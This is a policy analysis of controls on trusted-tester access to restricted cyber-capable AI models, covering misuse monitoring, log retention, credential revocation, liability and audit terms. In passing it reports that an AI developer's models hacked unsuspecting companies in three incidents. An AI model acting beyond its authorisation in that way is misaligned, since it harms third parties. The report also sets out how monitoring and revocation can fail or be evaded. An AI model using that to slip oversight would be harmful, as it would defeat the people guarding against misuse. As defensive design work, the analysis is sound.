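Amazon's rules have changed since Anthropic introduced retention. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 only if they let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Until then, this data had stayed with Amazon for every model on Bedrock. Security analysts at Securosis complained that Amazon had gone from a neutral broker to "a passthrough".

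Amazon has since stopped sharing the data. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps Fable traffic in its own systems for up to 30 days, and its own staff do the human review that Anthropic requires. The old sharing setting still exists, but it no longer sends anything to Anthropic.

Anthropic says it limits its cyber program on Bedrock because automated flags there get no human review. This is slightly puzzling, because Amazon describes such reviews for Fable. Both statements could be true if the program needs Anthropic's own reviewers, who know which work each tier permits, but neither company says that it does.

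The limit also means that Bedrock customers can join only if Amazon doesn't store their traffic. Anthropic presumably grants exemptions to organisations it trusts. But if somebody stole a login from one of them, Amazon would have no prompts or outputs for anyone to examine.

On Google Cloud, a partner has to agree to logging and data sharing separately. An administrator first accepts Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, under which Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. The addendum covers Mythos and Fable, as well as the Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them in the verification program. The administrator then turns on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and each location. According to Google Cloud's *PublisherModelConfig*, the technical reference for this setting, Google rejects requests to a model that requires sharing if the customer hasn't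 turned sharing on.

It is unclear whether the shared data leaves Google's environment. Anthropic's retention page says the stored data stays there, but Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 must share it with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Perhaps Anthropic's tools analyse the data without moving it. A partner whose prompts include unpatched flaws should ask both companies about this before turning the setting on.

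Google stores the logs for its own security model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), inside the customer's environment, and exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review. Anthropic and OpenAI have been moving towards something similar.

### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Anthropic's replacement for zero retention is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works when a customer turns on all its options:

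1. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic across sessions and accounts. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. Any flag goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate it. Nobody at Anthropic has to review the content.

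*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The system runs automated checks across related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in another version, on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the content if it wants to appeal.

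This difference in who sees a flag matters for a trusted-tester program. An honest partner is the best judge of most flags, because it knows whether its red team had permission to attack a given server. But if the person misusing the model also runs the partner's security team, a flag sent only to the partner goes to that person. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would learn in that case. OpenAI would at least know that something serious had happened and could ask questions or suspend the account.

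Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He added that zero retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes the same point about Anthropic's system, under which customers have to staff the alert queue themselves. A bank already has people who do this work, but a ten-person testing firm may have only the testers whose requests caused the alerts.

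Customer-held logs are also easier for a dishonest customer to destroy. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring storage in which nobody, including the customer's administrators, can edit or erase the logs for 30 days.

Neither system was fully available by early December. Anthropic planned a phased release in the autumn, and its developer documentation already lists the arrangement for eligible organisations, but its program page still says general availability is to come. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes customer-held keys and storage as planned. Meanwhile, eligible Bedrock customers get zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 through 31 December. This keeps banks and hospitals as customers, but nobody can compare their requests over time during those months.

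OpenAI seems to be further along. Its documentation lists Private Safety Processing as a setting customers can use once they have set up storage for it. If a project has zero retention and its GPT-6 Cyber requests fail, OpenAI tells the customer to check that Private Safety Processing is set up. So OpenAI evidently relies on it for its most restricted cyber model.

Customers also lose some features under Anthropic's system. Under its new form of zero retention, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. A partner that scans its code this way would have to send the requests individually.

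### Why most alarms are false

Automated monitoring has to find a few bad requests among a great many good ones. Take an illustrative program whose testers' accounts send 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of which come from an intruder. A detector catches 90% of the intruder's requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

true alarms = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,000

About one alarm in 557 is real. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each, a day's alarms take about 167 hours to review, or a full working day for 21 people. A better catch rate barely helps, since catching all of the intruder's requests would add only one true alarm. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-flag rate from 0.5% to about 0.0009%.

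Checking accounts instead of single requests makes the task much easier. Suppose the same million requests come from 5,000 accounts and the intruder uses one of them. A detector that checks each account once a day, with the same error rates, would produce about 25 false alarms and have a 90% chance of flagging the intruder's account. One person could review those alarms in a day, at 15 minutes each. The error rates might also improve, because a day's activity contains more evidence than one request. This is a good reason to store data long enough to compare requests, wherever it is stored.

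#### Approved work that looks like an attack

A detector in a trusted-tester program would probably have a false-positive rate above 0.5%. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of a hidden threat, a set of conversations that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. An authorised penetration test has the same pattern, because the tester studies a system, finds a weakness and writes an exploit for it. Comparing requests over time helps to distinguish attackers from ordinary customers, but it helps much less to distinguish them from authorised testers. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of the testers' requests, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms a day.

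A monitor could reduce the number of urgent reviews by checking flagged work against a list of approved tests. If a bank has told the developer that its red team will attack a certain payment server this week, an exploit for that server needs no urgent review, but one for another company's server does. The partner would have to supply the list and keep it current.

#### Identity signals

An identity log avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on what the tester asks. Several signals would be suspicious whether the request was for an exploit or a website:

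- The account appears on a computer the partner doesn't recognise.
- Someone uses it from two distant cities within an hour.
- It is active while its owner is on holiday.
- It sends hand-typed requests for 20 hours a day.

Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that it found this misuse hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

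Identity signals produce false alarms too, because testers travel, VPNs can hide where people are, and an AI agent may have a legitimate reason to run overnight. These signals also miss a tester who types in questions for a friend. Still, a partner can often settle an identity alarm by asking the employee whether the activity was theirs, whereas it may need hours to decide whether an exploit was part of an approved test.

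The partner has records of who is on holiday and which laptops it owns, and the developer has records of when each account sent requests. They could compare these records every day without sharing any prompts. To check the partner's side of the comparison, the developer would need a contractual right to inspect the partner's records.

### Logs as a target

Partners have a serious objection to handing over content logs. A bank that asks a hazardous model to test its payment system sends the system's code and gets back a list of ways to break in. Until the bank repairs the flaws, anyone who steals that conversation can use it to attack the system. If a developer keeps such conversations for 200 partners in one place, a single theft could expose many partners.

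Some partners also have legal reasons to keep the data themselves. If they store it with a new company, they may have to notify all their customers and change their contracts, and strict rules govern who may read material such as privileged legal documents. The financial technology company FIS, a Project Glasswing partner, welcomed Anthropic's new system because it would keep the retained data in FIS's own account and send flags directly to its security team.

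Moving the logs to the partners would prevent one theft from exposing every partner's logs, but it would also create many smaller targets with uneven security. A large bank can probably protect its own logs well, but a volunteer open-source project would probably be safer leaving its logs with Anthropic, which has a dedicated security team. The choice should depend on the partner, and Anthropic's system allows this by making customer-held storage optional.

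Deleting logged content after 30 days limits what a thief can take, although some flaws stay unrepaired for longer. The exception that lets Anthropic keep flagged conversations for two years is more worrying. Classifiers flag what looks like an attack, so those conversations are the most likely to contain working exploits. A developer could delete a flagged conversation as soon as a reviewer confirms that the work was approved, and keep only a note of the decision.

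Partners can also create long-lived logs by accident. On Anthropic's business plans, the Compliance API can hold transcripts of coding sessions run on testers' own machines for six years, unless the partner has set a shorter period or has zero retention for those sessions. A partner's security team should check this setting before its first test.

Identity and administrative logs are much less dangerous to keep than content logs because they contain no code or exploits, although they hold personal data about employees. A program could reasonably keep them for a year or more and delete most content after 30 days. An investigator who discovered an old intrusion could then at least establish which account the intruder used and when, and the partner could work out which of its systems the account's tester had been examining.

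## Revocation: how fast access can be ended and what cannot be recalled

When a log shows that someone else is using a tester's account, the partner or the developer has to stop them. Revocation withdraws access before it was due to end, whereas expiry ends it on a date fixed in advance. For example, OpenAI will remove the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move to another model by then. Suspension stops access during an investigation, and narrowing removes only part of it, as when a developer moves a red team to a lower tier. Suspension is usually the right response to suspicion alone, because an innocent tester can get the access back.

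### Where to make the cut

| Level | Who can act | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Key or token | The partner's administrator | Any program that uses the same one |
| User | The partner's administrator | Nobody |
| Workspace | The partner's administrator or the developer | Everyone who works in it |
| Cloud account | The partner, the cloud company or the developer | Every program running in that account |
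| Partner organisation | The developer | All the partner's testers |
| Whole model | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | Everyone |

Revoking only the credentials known to be compromised spares innocent testers, but it may leave the intruder with another credential that nobody has discovered. Revoking access more broadly is safer against the intruder but much worse for everyone else, as the shutdown of 12 June 2026 showed.

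### From suspicion to restored access

Suppose a bank's security team notices on a Friday evening that a tester's account is active on an unfamiliar computer. The response would go roughly like this:

1. **Detect.** The bank phones the tester to ask whether the login was theirs. If nobody answers, it treats the login as stolen.
2. **Decide.** Somebody on duty suspends the account without waiting for a meeting.
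3. **Cut the credential.** The bank disables the account in its own login system and deactivates any API keys the tester could have copied.
4. **End open sessions.** The bank signs the account out everywhere, since an intruder who is already inside doesn't need to log in again.
5. **Reach the other copies.** The bank or the developer switches off the same permission in any linked cloud account.
6. **Confirm.** Somebody checks that the old credentials really fail.
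7. **Restore.** The tester gets new credentials once the bank knows how the old ones leaked.

Anthropic's *User management* describes an emergency sign-out for the Enterprise plan that ends a person's sessions on every browser and device. Tokens held by apps stop working within an hour. The person can sign in again immediately, so the bank should disable the login before it ends the sessions. A sign-in already under way can also finish up to five minutes after the sign-out, so the bank may need to repeat it. To trigger the sign-out from software, the bank needs a special administrative key, which Anthropic advises customers to create in advance.

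Signing somebody out also leaves their API keys working and their coding sessions running on Anthropic's servers, where the sessions get new credentials automatically. Scheduled jobs keep starting new sessions, so an intruder who set up a nightly job on Friday could still have Claude working for them on Monday. Nobody else in the bank can sign out the organisation's primary owner, which is a good reason not to use that account for everyday testing.

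According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, a personal API key stops working when the company removes its user, but a workspace key keeps working. A service account's key also keeps working, even if the company removes the employee who created it. A tester who copied a workspace key before leaving can therefore use it until it expires or an administrator deactivates it.

For programs that use federated tokens, an administrator revokes access by archiving the rule that lets them obtain tokens. Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule* explains that new tokens stop immediately, but those already issued last until they expire, which could be almost 24 hours later if the customer chose the longest setting. The administrator must archive the rule before the service account, because Anthropic won't archive a service account while a live rule still points to it (Anthropic's *Archive Service Account*).

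The same permission may exist in several places. Anthropic lets a partner link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects and switch on its tier in each one. For Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's administrative interface cannot manage members or API keys, so the partner presumably has to use Amazon's. OpenAI has separate Daybreak switches for ChatGPT workspaces and API projects, and tells customers to allow about 10 minutes for a workspace change and up to 15 for a project change. Neither developer appears to have published how quickly a withdrawal reaches a cloud provider.

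Checking that access has ended is worthwhile because removals sometimes fail. In *Claude AI*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Feist (2026) reported that adding Claude users through Microsoft's directory worked, but that removing them there left them in Claude. This is one customer's experience from January, and the fault may have been fixed since. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* repeats a more worrying claim, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, that Anthropic suspended a company's Team plan and locked out its administrators while the company's API keys kept working. Whether or not this happened, a developer should disable a partner's API keys before locking out the only people there who could delete them.

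Before restoring access, the bank should also look for anything the intruder added, such as a new user. It should check administrative keys especially carefully because they keep working after the person who created them leaves.

### How the news travels between organisations

A company that dismisses a tester usually removes them from its own directory first. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is the standard for copying such changes to the outside services a company uses. Anthropic and OpenAI both support it, but not for every customer. Anthropic, for example, does not offer it on Team plans (*Set up JIT or SCIM provisioning*).

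Changes to a customer's directory take time to reach the AI provider. At Anthropic this usually takes minutes but can take several hours when the system is busy, and Microsoft's directory sends changes only every 40 minutes. OpenAI's *SCIM Integration FAQ* reports that most directories sync every 30 to 40 minutes, although some, such as Okta, sync immediately. Anthropic's customers can start a sync by hand, which takes about a minute per 100 members, but OpenAI's customers can't. If a customer's administrator removes someone directly from ChatGPT, the next sync may add them back because the company's directory still lists them.

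SCIM notifies a service that a user has been removed, but the service must end the user's sessions and revoke their API keys itself. WorkOS, whose software connects company directories to both developers, warns in *SCIM Deprovisioning Is a Promise Your App Probably Breaks* (2026) that sessions and keys often keep working after the user is removed. WorkOS sells login software and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but Anthropic's account of which keys remain active supports the warning.

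Newer standards deal with open sessions. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation approved final versions of the Shared Signals Framework, which lets organisations send each other security events as they happen, and of the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines some of those events (OpenID Foundation, 2025). *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* includes events for a revoked session, a changed credential, a device that no longer meets the company's rules and a change in a user's risk level (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025).

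If the bank's security software found malware on a tester's laptop, the bank's login system could send the developer a message that the device no longer complies. The developer would match the device to the tester's open session and end it, perhaps within seconds. CAEP lets the receiver, here the developer, decide how to respond, so the developer's contract with the bank would have to require it to act.

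Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced support for CAEP. An Anthropic partner can imitate part of it with software that triggers the emergency sign-out whenever the partner's login system raises an alarm. OpenAI lets users view their sessions and log out of them remotely, but *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* excludes accounts linked to a company's single sign-on. OpenAI requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red, so testers with access to its most permissive models can't use that feature.

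### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the loss of a credential and the moment it stops working. Suppose a credential lasts for a time *T* and a thief copies it at a random moment. Its remaining life is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*, so if nobody notices the theft, the average window is *T*/2:

| Credential | Life | Average window if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
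| API key on weekly replacement | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Federated token, longest setting | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Federated token, default setting | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Federated token, setup wizard's suggestion | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

Noticing the theft helps only if the partner acts before the credential expires. If the partner always cuts it off a time *D* after the theft, and *D* is shorter than *T*, then

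average window = *D* − *D*² / (2*T*)

If a key expires weekly and the provider takes one day to revoke it, the average time that access continues falls from 3.5 days to about 22 hours. A one-day response makes no difference for a one-hour token, which will already have expired.

Thieves don't always steal keys at random times. Malware that copies each new key as an engineer saves it gives them nearly the full seven days of use, and it can then copy the next key.

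Short credential lifetimes would not have ended the April 2026 leak of Mythos Preview. The group reportedly used a contractor's legitimate login, and someone with such a login can get a new credential whenever the old one expires. About two weeks passed between the group's reported first access and Bloomberg's story. Covering 14 days takes two weekly keys or 336 consecutive one-hour tokens, and the tokens are hardly more trouble because Anthropic's own software fetches each new one automatically.

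Against an insider, the sum is different:

window = time to notice + time to decide + time for the cut to take effect

In the April leak, detection apparently took at least 14 days of a window that lasted at most 21. Removing an hour's delay from the last term would have shortened even a 14-day window by only 0.3%, so a developer who wants to shorten a leak like this one would do better to work on detection. Short-lived credentials are still worth having, because they stop a thief who finds a key in an old log file and can't get another.

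### What revocation cannot recall

After revocation, a person keeps whatever they already had, but they can't get new outputs from the model unless they have a copy of its weights.

Working exploits and findings (descriptions of flaws) are easy to copy and hard to track down, but they lose value as users install fixes. Repairing the flaw is the closest thing to a recall. After a leak, the developer should use its content logs to work out which unrepaired flaws the intruder saw, and ask the software's owners to fix those first. If a partner has zero data retention, those logs may not exist, and the owners would have to guess which flaws to fix first.

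Revoking access or patching software does not remove what a tester has learned. A contractor who spent six months testing a bank's payment system remembers how it is built, and may have learned which prompts get the most out of the model.

#### Watermarks

Mistral didn't recover any copies of miqu by watermarking it, although a watermark unique to each recipient can identify the leaker. Watermarks in a hosted model's outputs are less reliable. Google marks text from its Gemini models by slightly favouring certain words where several would do, but acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken detection. Exploits are even harder to watermark because they may be only a few lines long, and the model has fewer alternatives to choose from when the code has to run.

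#### Certified deletion

A contract can require a departing partner to certify that it has deleted its model outputs, but the certificate is poor evidence that no copy exists. After Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users, it relied on the consultancy's certification that it had deleted the data. In 2018, the New York Times reported that it had seen some of the raw data. A certificate does give the developer a stronger legal claim if a copy turns up later.

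Requiring partners to delete everything would sometimes do harm. A bank that erased its list of unrepaired flaws, for example, would be less safe. A better contract term would let partners keep findings about their own systems and require them to delete everything else, including exploits for flaws they have already fixed.

#### Encrypted hardware

Of the three remedies, only encrypted hardware can make a copy of the weights useless. The developer stores the encrypted weights on somebody else's server. When the server starts, its processor produces a signed report of the software it is running. If the report matches what the developer approved, the developer releases the decryption key to the processor, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory. Anyone who copies the files gets only scrambled data, and the developer can end access by refusing the next request for a key. A server that is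 already running may continue until it restarts, unless its software needs regular permission to keep running.

This is an improvement for weights at a cloud company, but it depends on nobody tampering with the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat such protections on Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that sign the reports, so a dishonest host could fake an approved server. A developer can perhaps trust a large cloud company's guarded data centre, but it shouldn't rely on this hardware to protect a hazardous model's weights in a partner's own building. The hardware also doesn't protect outputs, which have to leave it to be useful.

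### When a defender loses the model

A partner can lose access without having done anything wrong. Anthropic's program page says the company can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its service terms are broader, allowing it to suspend or end a whole program, or one customer's access, "with notice, if any", as the program's terms specify. Some grounds are predictable. OpenAI says an individual can lose Daybreak approval by switching off Advanced Account Security.

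Developers need the power to suspend access without warning, because advance notice would give a suspected thief time to copy more. But an honest partner is most likely to be suspended at a bad moment. For example, a hospital's security team responding to an attack on a Saturday night might log in from home on borrowed laptops, work for 20 hours and ask the model to reproduce the attacker's exploit. To a monitoring system, this looks much like a stolen account. If the developer suspends it automatically, the hospital loses its best tool in the middle of the attack.

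The contract can reduce this danger without weakening revocation. When the developer suspects a leak, it could cut access first and then, within the hour, phone a named person at the partner other than the account's owner. When access is ending for a reason unrelated to the partner's conduct, such as the retirement of an old model, the developer can give weeks or months of notice.

Appeals also need to be faster. Anthropic's program page describes no quicker way for a partner to regain access than the seven-day wait for rejected applicants. A partner that uses Mythos through a cloud company and has to be approved again would wait about five more business days after approval. An on-call reviewer could settle many cases in an hour, since the question is often just whether the person using the model is the approved tester. The partner could help by warning the developer when an emergency begins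 and listing the people and devices involved.

The developer should also narrow a partner's access before withdrawing it entirely. A partner with one suspicious account could lose only that account, or drop temporarily to a lower tier.

No contract term would have kept Mythos running through the June shutdown, so a partner needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same developer. Having approved access from both Anthropic and OpenAI would help, although one government order could affect both. An open-weight model on the partner's own hardware is weaker, but nobody else can switch it off. The partner should install it in advance and occasionally work for a day without the restricted model to find out which jobs stop.

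## Liability, audit rights and confidentiality terms

Cutting off a stolen login does nothing for a hospital that an intruder has already used it to attack. Somebody has to bear that loss, and the contract between developer and partner settles part of the question in advance. The same contract determines whether the developer may check a partner's security and whom a tester may warn about a flaw. Eight kinds of clause matter most:

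- Account responsibility makes the partner answer for whatever happens under its account.
- An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims.
- A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other.
- Fixed damages set the price of a breach in advance, so nobody has to prove the size of the loss.
- An insurance clause requires a party to hold a policy that could pay a claim.
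- An audit right lets one party inspect the other's records.
- An incident notice clause sets how soon a party must report a suspected leak.
- A confidentiality clause restricts what each party may reveal.

A cap can take away most of the value of account responsibility, and an exception to the cap can restore it.

### Who pays for a stolen login

Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $2 million a year under the standard published terms. An intruder steals a tester's login, uses the model to build an exploit and attacks a hospital, which loses $100 million.

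Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the bank "responsible for all activity under its account". They cap each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, here $2 million, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities. The bank must indemnify Anthropic against outsiders' claims about the bank's prompts or about violations of the usage policy by the bank or its users.

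If the hospital sues Anthropic and wins, the bank could owe the full $100 million if the indemnity covers the intruder. Otherwise, Anthropic has a claim against the bank for at most $2 million. Both readings are possible. The intruder isn't the bank or, in the ordinary sense, one of its users, but Anthropic could argue that the bank's responsibility for its account makes the intruder's activity the bank's own. An arbitrator would decide, and because arbitration is usually private, other partners might never learn the answer.

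OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 leaves less room for this argument. Its customer indemnity covers claims about any use that breaks the agreement, without specifying whose use. The indemnity is not subject to a 12-month cap. A newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, so the wording may have changed.

The developers promise their customers much less. Anthropic indemnifies them only against claims that their paid use of the service infringes intellectual property. If somebody stole the bank's list of unrepaired flaws from Anthropic's logs, the bank could claim for breach of confidentiality, but only up to $2 million. Under the 2025 agreement, an OpenAI customer could also claim indirect losses after such a breach, although the 12-month cap would usually still limit the total. Anthropic accepts no liability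 for the consequences of suspending a customer, so a hospital that lost access during an attack would probably have no claim under the contract.

### Beta terms and unpublished terms

Anthropic has a harsher clause for services in "pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form". It offers no indemnity for them and limits its liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees over the previous 12 months, whichever is less. The bank could recover at most $1,000, and a volunteer who had used only free credits might recover nothing. The clause doesn't reduce what the customer owes Anthropic.

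OpenAI's 2025 agreement excludes all liability for beta services. It also warns that they haven't had the same security measures and audits as OpenAI's other services, which is a concern for any partner uploading source code. ConductAtlas still found the liability exclusion in a version from August 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, exclude beta services from OpenAI's indemnities and count "early access" as beta.

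It is unclear whether these clauses apply to trusted-tester programs. The name Claude Mythos Preview suggests that Anthropic's clause applied to its program in April. But Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 on paid plans, and its terms cover trusted-access programs in a separate clause that doesn't mention beta services. Under that clause, Anthropic shows customers any additional program terms before they get access, and customers must accept those terms to join.

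Most of those program terms are unpublished. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients must accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic's public index of legal documents, the *Trust & Compliance Center*, doesn't list the addendum, and the text doesn't appear to be available elsewhere. The terms of OpenAI's Daybreak Partner Program don't appear to be public either.

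Applicants can read the terms before accepting them, and Anthropic lets them download a copy. The secrecy mainly affects outsiders, who can't tell whether a partner faces a $100 million indemnity or almost no liability. Large companies have probably negotiated their own agreements, so the published terms are the best guide to what a small testing firm gets. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud are still subject to Anthropic's commercial terms or another agreement with Anthropic.

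### The injured hospital

The contract between Anthropic and the bank doesn't bind the hospital. Since the hospital never agreed to a liability cap, it could sue either company for its full loss. In an ordinary negligence case, it would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the harm.

The best evidence against the bank would be that it lacked a control it had attested to having. The hospital might argue that Anthropic had ignored signs of a stolen login. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, but they are more willing when the company could have foreseen it. A developer that restricts a model because criminals could misuse it would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

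The hospital would also need records that it doesn't have. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic after it disclosed that its models had hacked unsuspecting companies in three incidents. According to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Anthropic hadn't released the relevant logs, and the members wanted to know whether it had been negligent. Without those logs, a company injured this way would struggle to prove negligence, although a court can order a defendant to produce them.

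A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would help the victims of a runaway agent, but it might not help the hospital in this example, because the model did what the intruder asked.

A contract can give enforceable rights to someone who isn't a party to it. Google Cloud requires companies that resell its advanced AI to give Google such rights in their contracts with customers. A developer could likewise require its partners to include these rights in their subcontracts, so that it could act directly against a subcontractor, which a flow-down clause alone may not allow. Developers and partners could also give these rights to outsiders who are injured, but they have little reason to expose themselves to more lawsuits.

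### Whether liability makes partners careful

A partner that has to pay for leaks should, in theory, spend money to prevent them. An illustrative calculation shows how a cap weakens this incentive. Suppose a security control costs $500,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 3% to 1%:

saving for everyone = 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million

The control is worth four times its cost. But if the contract and the partner's other legal exposure together limit its liability to $5 million, then

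saving for the partner = 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000

A partner that considers only its liability won't buy the control. The limit would have to exceed $25 million ($500,000 ÷ 0.02) to change that decision.

This calculation leaves out some good reasons for the partner to be careful. A stolen login could expose the partner's own flaws, and a public leak would embarrass it. For a bank testing its own systems, these reasons are probably stronger than liability, but they are probably weaker for a firm that tests other people's systems.

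Removing the liability cap doesn't give the partner enough financial reason to adopt the control if victims can't prove what caused the harm. Investigators may recover an exploit from the hospital's servers without learning which model wrote it, especially now that open-weight models can write some of the same exploits. If victims could prove the connection in one case out of five, the control would save a partner with unlimited liability an expected $400,000, which is still less than the control costs. The partner would have to expect to pay in more than a quarter of cases before the control was worthwhile.

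Insolvency has much the same effect as a liability cap. A testing firm with $5 million in assets can't pay more than that, whatever its contract requires. Unlimited liability is therefore most effective against large companies, which often have the strongest security already.

Requiring insurance would make more money available, but policies have limits and exclusions. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), a standard contract for its vendors, requires general liability insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence and another $1 million of umbrella cover, which pays when a main policy runs out. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, so it might not pay for misuse of a login. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. American insurers can now add a standard generative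 AI exclusion to general liability policies.

Insurance can make a partner less careful, because the insurer pays for a leak. The insurer can counter this by inspecting the partner's controls and charging more when they are missing, but it needs enough data on leaks to set a sensible price.

#### Penalties that don't depend on proving harm

Fixed damages work better if the partner owes them for a missing control rather than for the eventual harm. Suppose the developer inspects a third of its partners at random each year and charges $2 million for a missing control that costs $500,000. A partner that skips the control can expect to pay about $667,000 a year, so buying it is cheaper. If the developer inspected only a fifth, the expected payment would fall to $400,000 and the incentive would disappear.

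The $2 million charge equals the expected yearly harm from omitting the control. That match is useful because courts can refuse to enforce a fixed charge that works as a penalty. California law, which governs Anthropic's standard terms for US customers, generally upholds fixed charges in business contracts unless they were unreasonable when the parties agreed to them.

Fixed damages don't work against a firm that can't pay them. Revoking access works even against such a firm, and the developer can do it without going to court. A testing firm whose business depends on the model may fear losing access more than a lawsuit, but a company that rarely uses the model has little to lose.

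Severe penalties can also give a partner a reason to hide a leak. A contract should therefore reduce or waive the fixed sum when a partner reports a problem promptly, and keep the full sum for concealment and false attestations. Liability is useful for deciding who pays, but it is a poor substitute for inspection.

### Audit rights and incident notice

Anthropic's published customer terms don't contain a right to carry out such inspections. Two of its other standard agreements go further in some respects. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* covers companies that promote and support the use of Claude, and isn't the contract for its trusted-tester program. The three agreements compare as follows:

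| | Customers | Partner network | Vendors (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Promptly, if the customer believes somebody has compromised its account | Within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed incident | Within 48 hours of discovery, even if the facts are uncertain |
| Right to check | Customer must answer reasonable requests for information | Anthropic may examine relevant books and records at its own cost | Vendor must keep records, and Anthropic may examine its work product |
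| Usual cap | 12 months' fees | $50,000 | Total paid and payable under the agreement |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities and the partner's breaches of confidentiality | Indemnities and breaches of confidentiality or security |

Vendors have the strictest terms. They need Anthropic's written consent to use subcontractors and remain liable for those subcontractors. They must log who accesses Anthropic's protected information on their own systems, including user names and network addresses, and keep the logs for at least 90 days. Anthropic hasn't said whether the vendor in the Mythos Preview leak had signed these terms. If it had, and they applied to the system involved, its logs should have covered the whole reported period.

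A request for information is weaker than an inspection because the partner chooses what to send. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers request OpenAI's independent audit reports once a year, but doesn't appear to let OpenAI inspect its customers. Either company's unpublished program terms may add an audit right.

A good audit clause would set separate terms for routine checks and emergencies. The partner network agreement requires reasonable notice of a review and cooperation within ten business days. That is fine for a yearly check but much too slow when an unauthorized person may be using a login. For emergencies, the partner could agree to provide identity logs within hours. An independent inspector could do both kinds of check without seeing prompts or unrepaired flaws.

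The notice clauses are also ambiguous. "Promptly" could mean an hour to a security team and a week to a legal department. A partner might argue that a login an employee lent to a friend isn't "compromised", since nobody stole it. OpenAI's 2025 wording, which requires notice of "unauthorized access", covers that case more clearly. The vendors' rule that uncertainty doesn't delay notice would also suit a tester program.

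Anthropic and its partners should each have to notify the other of security breaches. The main customer terms put no matching duty on Anthropic to warn a partner when someone steals the partner's logged prompts, although a separate data-processing agreement may cover some cases. The partner needs that warning quickly so it can fix any flaws the stolen prompts reveal.

### The Glasswing confidentiality dispute

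Until May 2026, Glasswing partners couldn't share findings outside the program, although they could fix their own products. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a Firefox release on 21 April, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. The restriction mattered most when a partner found a flaw in software that many other organisations used.

Representative Josh Gottheimer raised this problem in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, released on 18 May 2026. He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be free to warn smaller ones running the same systems. He also urged OpenAI to allow such warnings in its program. Banking had the same problem, since JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners.

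Anthropic confirmed that it had relaxed the restriction on partners sharing Mythos cybersecurity findings. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports that the partners who had asked for confidentiality wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them.

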